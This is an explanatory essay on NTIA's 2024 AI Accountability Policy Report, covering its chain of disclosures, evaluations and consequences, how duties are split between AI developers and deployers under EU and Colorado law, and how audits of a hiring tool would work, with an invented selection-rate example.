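# The accountability framework of NTIA's AI Accountability Policy Report (March 2024)

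## What the report is and how its accountability chain works

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* in March 2024 (Goodman, 2024). The report covers how to hold companies and other organisations to account for the AI systems they build and use. Its principal author was Ellen P. Goodman, a Rutgers University law professor who was then an adviser at the agency. The report treats accountability as a chain. Information about an AI system makes it possible to evaluate the system, and the information and evaluations together give courts, regulators and customers grounds to penalise or reward whoever is responsible for it. The report ends with recommendations to the federal government.

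### NTIA and the origin of the report

NTIA's legal role is to advise the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its work concerns broadband access and radio spectrum. The report is also policy advice and created no duties for any company. Other agencies, or in some cases Congress, would need to carry out its measures.

Goodman brought the project to NTIA, where she spent about eighteen months as Senior Advisor for Algorithmic Justice. In the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Accountability Policy with Ellen P. Goodman* (2024), an interview from the month after she left, she said she had been writing about AI audits while governments were starting to require them. The EU was drafting its AI Act, the UK was developing AI "assurance" by analogy with financial audit, and some US states were demanding audits in particular settings. She concluded that these efforts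 would not produce meaningful accountability without much more infrastructure, and she wanted to work out what it should be. The work began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the public consultation opened afterward.

### The comment record

NTIA published that consultation, the *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, in April 2023 with 34 numbered questions. They covered definitions, practical matters (how long developers should keep records, what an audit costs and who should pay for it), and whether the lack of a federal AI law was a barrier. NTIA also asked, in a question that bears directly on the chain, whether accountability practices can have "meaningful impact in the absence of legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds".

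NTIA received more than 1,440 comments, and according to Goodman an NTIA employee read every one. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, about 175 from organisations or people writing on their behalf, and a few more from public officials. Of the 175, roughly 48% (about 84) came from industry, including trade associations, 37% (about 65) from advocacy groups, and 15% (about 26) from universities and other research bodies. NTIA staff also met interested parties and drew on published research.

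The individual commenters often wrote about something other than what NTIA had asked. Goodman recalled in the interview that the agency had asked fairly technical questions about auditors and disclosures, and that many of the replies were about jobs and copyright. About 47% of the individuals were alarmed that companies were training generative AI on copyrighted works without consent, payment or credit. Others feared malicious uses and weak controls, or doubted the people who build AI and make policy for it. The report leaves copyright almost wholly to other agencies, so the worry that the most commenters raised plays little part in its argument. Its footnotes mostly cite the organisations rather than the individuals.

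The comment record is good evidence of what different commenters want and why. It is weak evidence of how common a view is, because the commenters chose to take part and NTIA often describes the balance of opinion loosely, with phrases like "many commenters". It also cannot show that a measure works. For example, more than 90% of the organisations stressed the importance of data protection and privacy to accountable AI, so trade associations and their critics agree on that point. But finding out whether a federal privacy law would make AI developers more accountable would require studying places with such laws. Many of the industry commenters would also be subject to the duties under discussion, which is a reason to judge their arguments on the merits and discount their predictions a little.

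### What accountability means

Lechterman (2022), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, found that the use of the word "accountability" varies widely. Goodman has said that people in technology policy sometimes use it to mean only transparency or responsibility. Under her stricter definition, those who develop or deploy an AI system are accountable when they can assure others that the system is worthy of trust and when they face consequences if it is not.

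Assurance here means justified confidence that a system works as claimed, and in a trustworthy way, in the setting where it is used. An outsider might check whether the maker has substantiated its own claims, or whether the system meets baseline criteria of trustworthiness. Goodman borrows these criteria from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body. They include reliability, safety, security, privacy, explainability and fairness. The two checks can have different results, because a system can do everything its maker claims and still be unfair if the maker never claimed fairness.

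Goodman cites Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) for the underlying relation. Their paper, *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, defines accountability as a relation in which an agent must justify its conduct to a forum, and the forum supervises the agent, questions it and judges its justification. Either can be a group or a legal person, such as a company or a court. The relation has three necessary conditions. The agent must recognise the forum's authority to call it to account, the forum must be able to interrogate the agent, and this scrutiny must limit what the agent can do with the power others have delegated to it. Without recognition of the forum's authority, there is only "grace-and-favor reporting", a phrase Novelli and colleagues take from the accountability scholar Mulgan. A company does roughly this when it publishes whatever it likes about its model to readers who have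 no standing to demand more.

Goodman told the Technology Policy Institute's interviewer that AI accountability runs to anyone the system affects. Developers answer to deployers and deployers to users, but the people affected also include those who never chose the system, such as job applicants. She added that regulators see themselves as entitled to answers too. An AI system therefore has many forums, each with its own expectations and criteria, a difficulty that Novelli and colleagues call the problem of "many eyes". It is the counterpart of the better-known problem of "many hands", where so many parties contribute to an outcome that nobody can attribute it to any one of them.

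Accountability, unlike responsibility, requires someone else to answer to. A person can judge her own conduct and feel morally responsible, but, as Novelli and colleagues put it, to be accountable only to oneself is not to be accountable at all. A party can also be accountable without being morally responsible, since strict liability makes it answer for harm even when it was not at fault. Liability, a legal obligation to answer for harm, is narrower than accountability because it is only one of the consequences a party can face. For example, a customer who stops buying from a developer after a bad audit holds it to account without any court finding it liable.

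Official definitions of accountability still differ. Goodman notes that guidance from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, separates accountability from both responsibility and liability, while the joint US–EU glossary, whose definition is closest to NTIA's, treats accountability as an "allocated responsibility". The report is also inconsistent about consequences. In its introduction they are part of what accountability is, but in its glossary accountability "may require enforceable consequences". In the interview, Goodman supported the stronger reading, saying that accountability only occurs when choices have consequences, including good consequences for good choices.

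### The chain, link by link

NTIA's diagram of the accountability chain starts with an AI system or model and ends with accountability, with three links in between. A model is the component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the larger thing built around it. A tool that ranks job applicants can illustrate the chain.

The chain starts with disclosures, documentation and access, which Goodman calls information flow. Documentation records how a system was built and how it performs, covering its architecture, data, testing, limitations and appropriate uses. Disclosure gives other people some of that record in a form they can use, and access lets outsiders examine the system themselves. Goodman describes this as a mix of push and pull, in which developers and deployers push disclosures out and outsiders pull information from the system, subject to protections for privacy, security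 and intellectual property. The maker of the hiring tool would record whose applications it used for training, tell employers the relevant parts, and perhaps let a qualified researcher run test applications through the tool.

The next step is evaluation, a term that covers audits and red-teaming. An audit assesses a system's performance, or the process behind it, against transparent criteria. An auditor of the hiring tool, for example, might compare how often it recommends men and women with similar qualifications. The report uses "audit" only for independent evaluations, although NTIA's 2023 request for comment also referred to internal audits. Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.

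Liability, regulation and the market are the last link in the accountability chain. A rejected applicant can sue, and an agency that enforces discrimination law can investigate. Employers can buy a different tool, or buy more of this one if the audit went well.

NTIA calls the information and the evaluations accountability inputs, and the consequences outputs. Goodman gives the example of a policy that promotes disclosure of training data, performance limits and model characteristics for high-risk systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's rights or safety. "Disclosure alone does not make an AI actor accountable," she writes. Its effect depends on liability rules, regulation, and whether customers can use what they learn. Suppose the disclosure reveals that the hiring tool learned from the records of a firm that had hired almost nobody over fifty. The vendor faces no consequences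 unless a court, a regulator or an employer can act on it. A court needs a law that lets the applicant sue, a regulator needs jurisdiction over the vendor or the employer, and an employer needs the skill to read the disclosure and another tool to switch to. Evaluations have the same limitation. Goodman cites a comment in which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote that "assessments are themselves not a form of accountability".

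This was a shift from the consultation a year earlier, where "inputs" mostly meant the records and access that an audit needs, and NTIA gave audit results as an example of accountability "products". By 2024, NTIA treated audits as inputs for others to use. Goodman said in the interview that she and her colleagues thought of existing laws and law enforcers as the clients or customers of the inputs.

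The connections are looser than the word "chain" suggests. Information can reach a court or a buyer without any evaluation in between, some auditors test a system from outside without its maker's help, and a published audit itself becomes information. The model is also in some tension with NTIA's invitation to policymakers to consider its eight recommendations independently, on the ground that each would contribute. If inputs hold nobody to account by themselves, a government that adopted only the disclosure measures could end up with better-documented systems and little else. Goodman would probably answer that many of the documents are already usable under existing law, which is plausible for fraud or employment discrimination but less so for harms that no current law clearly covers. The report also has about twenty-five pages on producing inputs and only six or seven on using them, and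 Goodman leaves the question of how AI liability should work largely to courts, agencies and legislatures.

### Parties, stages and scope

The glossary in Appendix A defines "AI actor", which covers anyone with an active role in a system's life, but not developer, deployer, value chain or lifecycle. Their meanings come from the body of the report. Developers design and create models or systems upstream, and deployers use them downstream in a particular setting. One organisation can be both. For example, a hospital that fine-tunes a finished model, training it further on its own data, becomes a developer of the version it deploys. The AI value chain is everyone who handles a system, so it also includes vendors, buyers, testers and end users.

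The AI lifecycle is the series of stages a system goes through. Goodman cites a NIST draft that lists seven: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building and training the model, verifying and validating it, deployment, operation and monitoring, and use and impact. NTIA observed in 2023 that the stage at which an audit takes place affects which questions it answers and who benefits. An audit of the hiring tool before release can examine the training data, but it can't show whether employers will treat the ranking as advice or reject everyone in the bottom half.

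The report covers only part of this large field. Goodman concentrates on developers and deployers as the most relevant parties for policy, while granting that users and others can cause harm too. She deals with questions common to all sectors and accepts that the form of accountability will vary among them. She leaves copyright mostly to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which had their own inquiries under way. She calls for federal privacy legislation and warns that documentation and audits can expose personal data, but says little else about privacy.

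The AI Accountability Policy Report also does not cover open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had asked the Secretary of Commerce for a separate report on powerful open-weight models, and NTIA opened a consultation for it in February 2024. This is a sizeable omission for a framework that relies on information passing between developers and deployers, because a person who downloads the weights can alter and deploy the model without the developer knowing.

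## Dividing responsibility between developers and deployers

Applying the accountability chain requires deciding who must provide which information, and when. Goodman addresses this in section 2.3 of the report, about a page of text that also appears separately as NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024). She proposes that duties apply throughout a system's life cycle and match each party's role. She leaves the allocation of those duties to later work, and the EU and Colorado have both written allocations into law.

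### The case for each side

Control over an AI system shifts as the system moves along the value chain. Goodman doesn't assign the seven lifecycle stages in the NIST draft to parties, but the developer usually runs the first four, from planning and design to verification and validation. The deployer usually runs the next two, deployment and then operation and monitoring, although a developer that hosts the model on its own servers also has some control over operation. In the last stage, use and impact, the people affected, such as job applicants, have almost no control.

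The argument for placing duties on developers is that they make early decisions that affect everyone downstream, know things nobody else does, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. For example, only the vendor of a hiring tool can say whose applications it was trained on and retrain the original model. Goodman adds that some systems should not go into use until someone independent has evaluated them, a duty that applies when a system may not yet have a deployer. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, told NTIA that AI labs should assess risks before deployment and undergo third-party audits. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, wrote that testing a system under the terms of its intended deployment is insufficient, and that evaluators also need to be able to fine-tune it so that the developer finds out what other people could turn the model into.

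The argument for holding deployers responsible is that a system's effects depend on where and how it is used. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, wanted regulators to concentrate on operators, arguing that their choices do the most to determine how an algorithm affects society. Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses, argued that any duty to inform people about a tool should rest with the deployer, who exposes people to the application and creates the potential risk. This would put the duty on Databricks's customers instead of Databricks, but the argument is a good one for notices, because a job applicant deals with the employer and may never have heard of the vendor. Goodman also points out that some risks appear only in use, and that deployers sometimes use a system in ways its maker never intended.

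These arguments mostly concern different duties, because developers know how a model was made and deployers know what it does in a particular office or hospital. The arguments conflict only if one party must bear nearly all the responsibility, which is roughly what the Center for Data Innovation proposed for deployers. In a policy guide that Goodman cites, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, proposed that developers document a model's capabilities and limitations and that deployers assess the risks of a specific use "when equipped with necessary information from developers". This division depends heavily on developers providing that information.

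Fine-tuning complicates the division because it makes a deployer a developer as well. Goodman notes that it can reduce dangers in the original model or make them worse. If an employer fine-tunes a hiring tool on its own past hires, the vendor's test results describe the earlier version, so the employer has to test the new one. But the employer doesn't know what was in the original training data, so neither party has full information about the tool. Goodman also doesn't say how much change turns a deployer into a developer, which legislators will have to decide.

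### Information in both directions

Goodman reports that many commenters wanted accountability to cover an AI system's entire lifecycle and value chain, with each party responsible according to its role. She therefore concludes that developers and deployers share the duty to supply accountability inputs. Developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers should report refinements and actual impacts back so that developers can adjust their systems.

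Her example of information going downstream is an employer that relies on an AI system in hiring. The employer might need to know whether the population in the training data is similar enough to its own applicants, and how the designers guarded against bias. A single answer at the time of sale is not enough, for reasons given in a comment from the Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association. Vendors may train a tool on people who already hold the job, and applicants differ from them. Applicants and jobs also change over time. The Institute advised adjusting the algorithm once enough data on applicants and hires has accumulated. The employer holds that data, so information also has to go back upstream.

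Information also needs to flow back to developers. Goodman gives the example of an image generator, whose developer would need to know about later adaptations and adverse incidents to deal with deepfakes at scale. Without such knowledge, developers may make inaccurate claims about their products or fail to mention limitations. This information is harder to get, because people who adapt an image generator to make deepfakes won't tell its developer, and legitimate businesses have little reason to report embarrassing incidents to their suppliers. Goodman suggests that incident reports, audits and public disclosures could help with allocating responsibility, but section 2.3 does not identify any party that must file or read them.

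Later in the report, NTIA says that every party in the chain should vouch for its own part, as ideally happens in finance. A company that outsources its payroll relies on audited reports about the payroll processor's controls, and others then rely on the company's own audited accounts. The accounting firm PwC told NTIA that these reports make explicit how the processor's controls and the customer's controls depend on each other. An equivalent report on a hiring tool would state what the vendor had tested and what it assumed the employer would do, such as having a person read the applications near the cut-off.

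The analogy is useful because under it each party vouches only for what it controls. But components of an AI system that pass their own tests can still cause harm when combined. For example, a résumé reader might sometimes drop foreign qualifications. This does little harm if a recruiter later reads the original file. If the next component is a ranking model that penalizes missing qualifications, however, some qualified applicants will miss out on the job, even though each supplier can truthfully report that its component works as described. Someone therefore has to test the assembled system, and often only the deployer has all of it.

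### What supply chains hide

Matching duties to roles assumes that someone can find out who plays which role. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, questioned this a year before NTIA's report. Responsibility for a system is spread across several organisations, and each can see only part of the supply chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". They also point to AI sold as a service, which the supplier continues to run while the customer uses it, and to cross-border chains, which let companies exploit differences between legal regimes. A review of the paper in the law journal Jotwell concludes that often no single entity can legitimately answer for an algorithmic result, although most proposed regulation assumes that one can.

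This is a serious problem for Goodman's proposal, though I don't think it is fatal.

A party usually knows its immediate supplier and customer, so a duty to pass documents one step along the chain can work even when nobody sees the whole chain. Passing information several steps is harder, as with an incident report from an employer that bought a tool from a vendor that had built it on another company's model. As a partial remedy, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models proposed in its comment to NTIA that the federal government track the components and suppliers behind foundation models. Goodman mentions the idea, but her recommendations include registries only of high-risk deployments, incidents and audits.

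Information can also lose accuracy as it passes along the supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines a downstream developer that must explain each of its predictions. The developer can't probe an upstream model as it would one built in-house, so it has to build its explanation from those that other providers supply. The paper shows that this makes accurate explanations harder to give. A rejected applicant who asks for reasons could therefore get an inaccurate answer even if the employer and the vendor are both honest.

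There is less evidence about what developers tell deployers. *Disclosure or Marketing* (2026) examines the AI FactSheets that vendors fill in for public agencies in the GovAI Coalition. It draws on 20 hours of interviews with people who submit or use the sheets, an analysis of completed sheets, and a workshop. Participants described efforts to signal credibility, worries about the risks of disclosure, and conflicting expectations of what the sharing was for. The interviews are good evidence of motive and suggest that a vendor may treat the form partly as a sales document, but they can't establish how often the sheets mislead buyers.

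On open platforms, developers and deployers may never deal with each other. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports on surveys of people who publish models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and of software developers who reuse them. The researchers asked both groups 16 identically worded questions, then asked the publishers how much documentation they complete and the reusers how they cope when it is missing. They describe the relationship as one of "producer-consumer misalignment".

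### How the EU and Colorado allocate duties

The EU's AI Act and Colorado's law on automated decisions both divide duties by role, and both cover hiring. The EU Act calls the developer a "provider". *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives the example of a bank that builds a recruitment application on another company's general-purpose model. The model's maker publishes a summary and gives the bank specified information about the model, and a written agreement between them may add more. The bank, as provider of the finished system, gives instructions for use to the human resources department that operates it. That department oversees the system, tells applicants what part it played in the decision, and must be able to explain the decision's main elements to any applicant who asks.

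The EU has postponed most of this. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Colorado went further and replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The act would have imposed a duty of care on developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concern about overregulation and cites the EU's delay as one sign of that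 concern. The new act applies from 1 January 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new act drops the duty of care and consists largely of duties to pass on information, keep records and let people contest decisions.

| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 |
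| --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes on a developer's duties by changing a system | Under Article 25, anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk | Anyone whose deliberate change materially alters the system's use and brings it under the act, with an exception for internal use |
| What the developer owes the deployer | Instructions for use, covering performance and limitations | Intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions, and notice of material updates |
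| What the deployer owes the developer | Relevant monitoring information, and immediate notice of serious incidents | Nothing |
| What the deployer owes the person affected | Notice of the system's use, and an explanation on request | Notice before use, a plain description within 30 days of an adverse outcome, a way to correct data, and human review where commercially reasonable |

The EU Act would come much closer than Colorado's law to giving Goodman's employer the information it needs. Colorado requires the vendor to describe the categories of data it trained on, to the extent known. "Job applications and hiring outcomes" might satisfy that requirement without telling the employer whether its own applicants resemble the people in the data. The EU Act requires the system's instructions to cover, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups and relevant information about the training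 data.

She uses an image generator to show why developers need information from deployers, but neither law would generally require deployers to send it in that case. Colorado's act covers decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, and the EU's reporting duty for deployers applies to high-risk systems, which don't normally include image generators.

The laws also treat fine-tuning differently. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an employer that substantially modifies a high-risk hiring tool becomes its provider and takes on a provider's full duties. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that tool, but it generally has to cooperate and hand over the necessary information. In Colorado, the employer probably doesn't become a developer if it uses the modified tool only internally. If the modification changed the tool's intended use, the original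 vendor isn't the developer either, so no one has to provide documentation, although the employer still has a deployer's duties to applicants. If the intended use stayed the same, the vendor remains the developer, but its documents describe a version the employer no longer uses.

Colorado's definitions also give developers a reason not to ask how their components are used. Under the act, a company is not a developer if its component ends up in a covered system without its actual knowledge. That is fair to a company that could not have known, but it means developer status ends at about the point where Cobbe and colleagues found that companies lose sight of how their components are used. Deployers don't have to send back information that would help those companies see further.

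After an adverse decision, a Colorado employer must offer the applicant a way to request details such as the tool's name, version and developer and the personal data it used, but only to the extent that the developer has supplied the necessary information. The developer may withhold trade secrets if it tells the employer that it has done so. Anyone who conducts a human review must have access to the principal factors behind the tool's output. The developer must provide instructions for the review, but its general duty to supply whatever the employer needs refers only to the notices.

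## Producing the inputs: information and evaluations

Section 3, the longest in NTIA's report, covers how to produce accountability inputs. It discusses information first, then evaluations, and finally the auditors, test data and computing power that evaluations need. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), which opens this part of the report, recommends requiring some disclosures and some access for outsiders, and leaving the rest voluntary. NTIA also wants disclosures updated regularly because AI systems keep changing.

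### Disclosure documents

NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) describes the documents that many developers already publish. A datasheet explains why a dataset's makers assembled it, what it contains, how they collected it and what uses they recommend. A model card gives one model's intended uses and predictable unintended ones, its performance for different groups and settings, its training and evaluation data, and ethical caveats. A system card covers a whole system and can show step by step how it turns an input into a ranking. For the hiring tool, the datasheet would describe the past applications used to train the tool, the model card would give the ranking model's error rates for men and women, and the system card would show what happens when the résumé reader passes its output to the ranking model.

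Developers decide how much to put in a model card. Many cite the same template, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, but their cards vary widely. NTIA's examples include two of Meta's cards from 2023, for models that are now obsolete. The LLaMA card broke the training data down by source, including 67% from CCNet (a filtered collection of web pages) and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. A few months later, the LLaMA 2 card said only that Meta had used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources", with none from its own products or services. Meta had published a breakdown before, so it probably knew enough to write another. Readers usually have no earlier card to compare, and as NTIA points out, they can't tell whether a developer is hiding something or doesn't know.

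Many commenters therefore wanted a standard format, in which a blank field would be easier to notice than a missing paragraph. If the format were voluntary, though, no one would be required to fill in the fields.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, such as whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour. According to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the ten developers in the first edition averaged 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in the latest edition, which was published in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave IBM 95 points and gave xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each.

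The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline in openness. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges, and the new ones are stricter. The set of companies also changed. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but the new indicators affect that comparison too. The spread of scores within 2025 is better evidence, because every company faced the same indicators. But seven companies submitted their own reports and the Index team wrote the other six, including those for xAI and Midjourney, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Some of the spread may therefore reflect companies' willingness to take part.

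Customers may also affect how much companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for upstream transparency (what goes into building a model). This is consistent with business buyers demanding information and getting it, although four companies is a small sample.

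### Incidents and outputs

Some disclosures concern what happens after release. In *AI Output Disclosures* (2024), NTIA supports databases of adverse incidents and wants them to include events that caused no actual harm. It expects that deployers would need incentives or a legal duty to contribute. It adds that its proposed registries of high-risk systems and audits must not reveal a system's weaknesses to attackers.

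The United States still had no central incident database in December 2025, when the Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, called for one. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) lists the Center for Data Innovation among the idea's supporters, even though the think tank opposes NTIA's approach to audits. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported incidents in 2025. The number is hard to interpret because it can rise when people use AI more or when they report more of what goes wrong.

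NTIA also wants people to be able to trace AI outputs. One method attaches a cryptographic signature to a file, and the signature stops matching if someone alters the content. Another embeds a watermark in the content itself so that it survives copying, though detection may be only probabilistic, particularly for text. Both methods could help someone trace a deepfake to the system that made it, but they can't show that a picture or a claim is true.

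### Access for outsiders

How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question. According to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a researcher checking whether an application has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes may need only its input and output data, or "black box" access. To find out why, the researcher would probably need more, such as the training data and records of design decisions. Evaluators need the most access when they want to know what damage a malicious person could do with an advanced model. The Alignment Research Center argued that these evaluators should be able to do anything that someone who stole the model's architecture and parameters could do. It cited the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in the city, as an example to follow.

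Access creates legal risks for researchers, security risks for companies and privacy risks for the people in the data. A company might sue a researcher for infringing copyright or for breaking its terms of service, for example by scraping data. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in Van Buren v. United States may have narrowed the federal computer-crime statute, but researchers are still worried, and several commenters proposed a legal safe harbour. Outsiders might also learn a company's trade secrets or ways around a system's safeguards. The company can reduce this risk by letting researchers query a model through a controlled interface instead of giving them a copy. To test for discrimination in lending, for example, researchers may need personal data about loan applicants. They can reduce the privacy risk by collecting less personal data and obscuring the sensitive parts before storing them.

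NTIA concludes that someone has to vet researchers before they see sensitive components. If the company does the vetting, it can turn away likely critics, which is a good argument for involving the government. The report recommends that federal agencies support access for researchers and evaluators.

### Kinds of evaluation

An evaluator can check a developer's claims or test the system against criteria that someone else has chosen. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) finds two advantages in checking claims: the answer is more often a plain yes or no, and consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims. But the developer chooses what to claim, so if a vendor promises only to save recruiters time, an auditor of fairness has nothing to check. Outside criteria avoid this problem, but someone has to set them, and NTIA notes that what counts as problematic discrimination depends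 on the law and norms of each field.

Companies can do either kind of evaluation themselves or have outsiders do it. Their own staff have full access, and Goodman accepts that internal evaluations are currently more mature than independent ones. Companies often keep the results private, and BSA, a software trade association, warned that they would examine their systems less thoroughly if they had to disclose what they found. But companies may also judge their own systems too leniently, so Goodman wants independent evaluations as well, which would often build on the internal ones.

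She also lists five things that an audit should cover. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the hiring tool.

| Element | What the auditor asks | For a hiring tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims | Is the system fit for its purpose, and do its performance, processes and controls match the claims? | Does it perform at this employer as the vendor said it would? |
| Risk levels | Has the system reduced risks enough for everyone with a stake in it? | Are qualified applicants losing out? |
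| Data | Is the data relevant, broad enough, of good quality and origin, and well governed? | Do the past applications resemble the present ones? |
| Process controls | Did the organisation consult those affected, and does it monitor the system, fix new risks and have someone independent of the project review it? | Can a manager outside the project stop its use? |
| Communication | Are documentation, disclosure and explanations adequate, and does the organisation report incidents? | Can a rejected applicant find out what the tool did? |

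An audit that just checks claims needs only the first element. The second will probably cause the most argument, because Goodman doesn't say how much risk reduction is enough, and competent auditors could disagree about that. She considers it critical that auditors disclose their scope and methods, especially when they weigh many factors without agreed standards.

### Risk tiers and the burden of proof

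NTIA doesn't want this much scrutiny for every system. NTIA's *Calibrate Accountability Inputs to Risk Levels* (2024) favours tiers and cites a commenter's "baseline plus" proposal, in which every system meets a common minimum and riskier ones have further obligations. The tiers can depend on how people use a system or on how capable it is, and these two criteria can put the same system in different tiers. A technically modest hiring tool may belong in a high tier because it affects people's jobs, while a very capable general model might deserve testing before anyone has decided how to use it. NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024) describes audits as "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model", but concedes that it is difficult to designate what is high-risk without a specific use in mind.

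Goodman thinks AI actors should bear the burden of proving, throughout a system's life, that it works as claimed and in a trustworthy way. She quotes a framework in which three advocacy groups criticise the alternative of leaving underfunded agencies or injured users to prove harm. One way to meet the burden is certification, in which an independent body states that a system has met criteria set in advance. Voluntary certification could help buyers choose between products. Goodman thinks it impractical to require certification of all AI systems before release, which would amount to licensing them.

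### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A vendor claims that its hiring tool has a selection-rate ratio of 0.92 between two groups, meaning that applicants in group B pass at 92% of the rate of applicants in group A. An auditor checks the records of one employer:

- Group A: 60 of 200 applicants pass, a rate of 0.30.
- Group B: 18 of 100 applicants pass, a rate of 0.18.
- The ratio is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60.

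The audit shows that group B passed at 60% of group A's rate at this employer over this period, but this doesn't prove that the vendor's claim was false.

The numbers are small enough that six more passes in group B would have raised the ratio to 0.80. A standard 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.38 to 0.96. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap this large if the tool passed both groups at the same rate. But it includes the claimed ratio of 0.92. With ten times as many applicants and the same pass rates, the interval would be about 0.52 to 0.70, and the auditor could say with some confidence that the claim doesn't hold at this employer.

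The vendor may also have tested the tool on different applicants. Suppose the tool passes half of the applicants who hold a certain professional licence and a tenth of those who don't, whichever group they belong to.

| | Licensed | Unlicensed | Total passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A at the employer | 50 of 100 pass | 10 of 100 pass | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Group B at the employer | 10 of 20 pass | 8 of 80 pass | 18 of 100 (18%) |

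This produces exactly the employer's figures, even though the tool treats applicants with the same licence status alike in both groups. If half of group A and 44% of group B held the licence in the vendor's test, the pass rates there would have been 30% and 27.6%, a ratio of 0.92. The vendor's claim and the auditor's finding would both be correct. The remaining question would be whether the job requires the licence, which can't be determined from selection rates.

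To find out whether something like this happened, the auditor needs the vendor's test report, including who the applicants were, which version of the tool was tested and what score counted as a pass. The auditor needs the same details from the employer, plus each applicant's group, qualifications and result. The datasheet would help show whether the tool was trained on data about people like these applicants, and a job analysis would show whether the licence matters for the work. Input and output data may not be enough even to calculate the 0.60, since hiring tools often don't record applicants' groups. Goodman notes that many organisations lack the data to test for discrimination.

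A ratio of 0.60 also falls below the four-fifths rule of thumb, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method disadvantages a group whether or not the employer intends it. The rule was never a strict legal threshold. Under the guidelines, a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference isn't statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. In April 2025 President Trump weakened federal enforcement by ordering agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact liability, the legal theory behind the rule. Rejected applicants can still sue on that theory themselves under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the order did not change.

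### Objections to audits

Commenters disagreed about whether independent AI audits were possible yet. Databricks and the trade association TechNet thought it was too early to require them, partly because agreed standards were lacking. NTIA replies that audits should at least be able to check claims about a system's performance, limitations and governance. Until standards mature, auditors will have to earn trust through their criteria and methods. NTIA's position is reasonable, but the example above shows that even a single ratio depends on which people the auditor tests and how many. A standard for hiring audits could specify both in advance.

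The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while another commenter, the Certification Working Group, called the costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Both could be right, since a sum that is trivial for a leading AI lab could put a small vendor out of business. Goodman suggests reducing the cost by sharing audit standards, building on internal assessments, offering help with compliance, and restricting auditors to specific questions instead of handing over all the data, but she does not estimate the savings.

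Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected more broadly on the day the report came out. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), she argued that American businesses should hire more AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers, and that voluntary frameworks adapt better. By contrast, NTIA argues in *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) that good evaluation could help AI development, and cites the researcher Rumman Chowdhury's remark that brakes help people drive faster. Neither side offers much evidence about how audits affect adoption.

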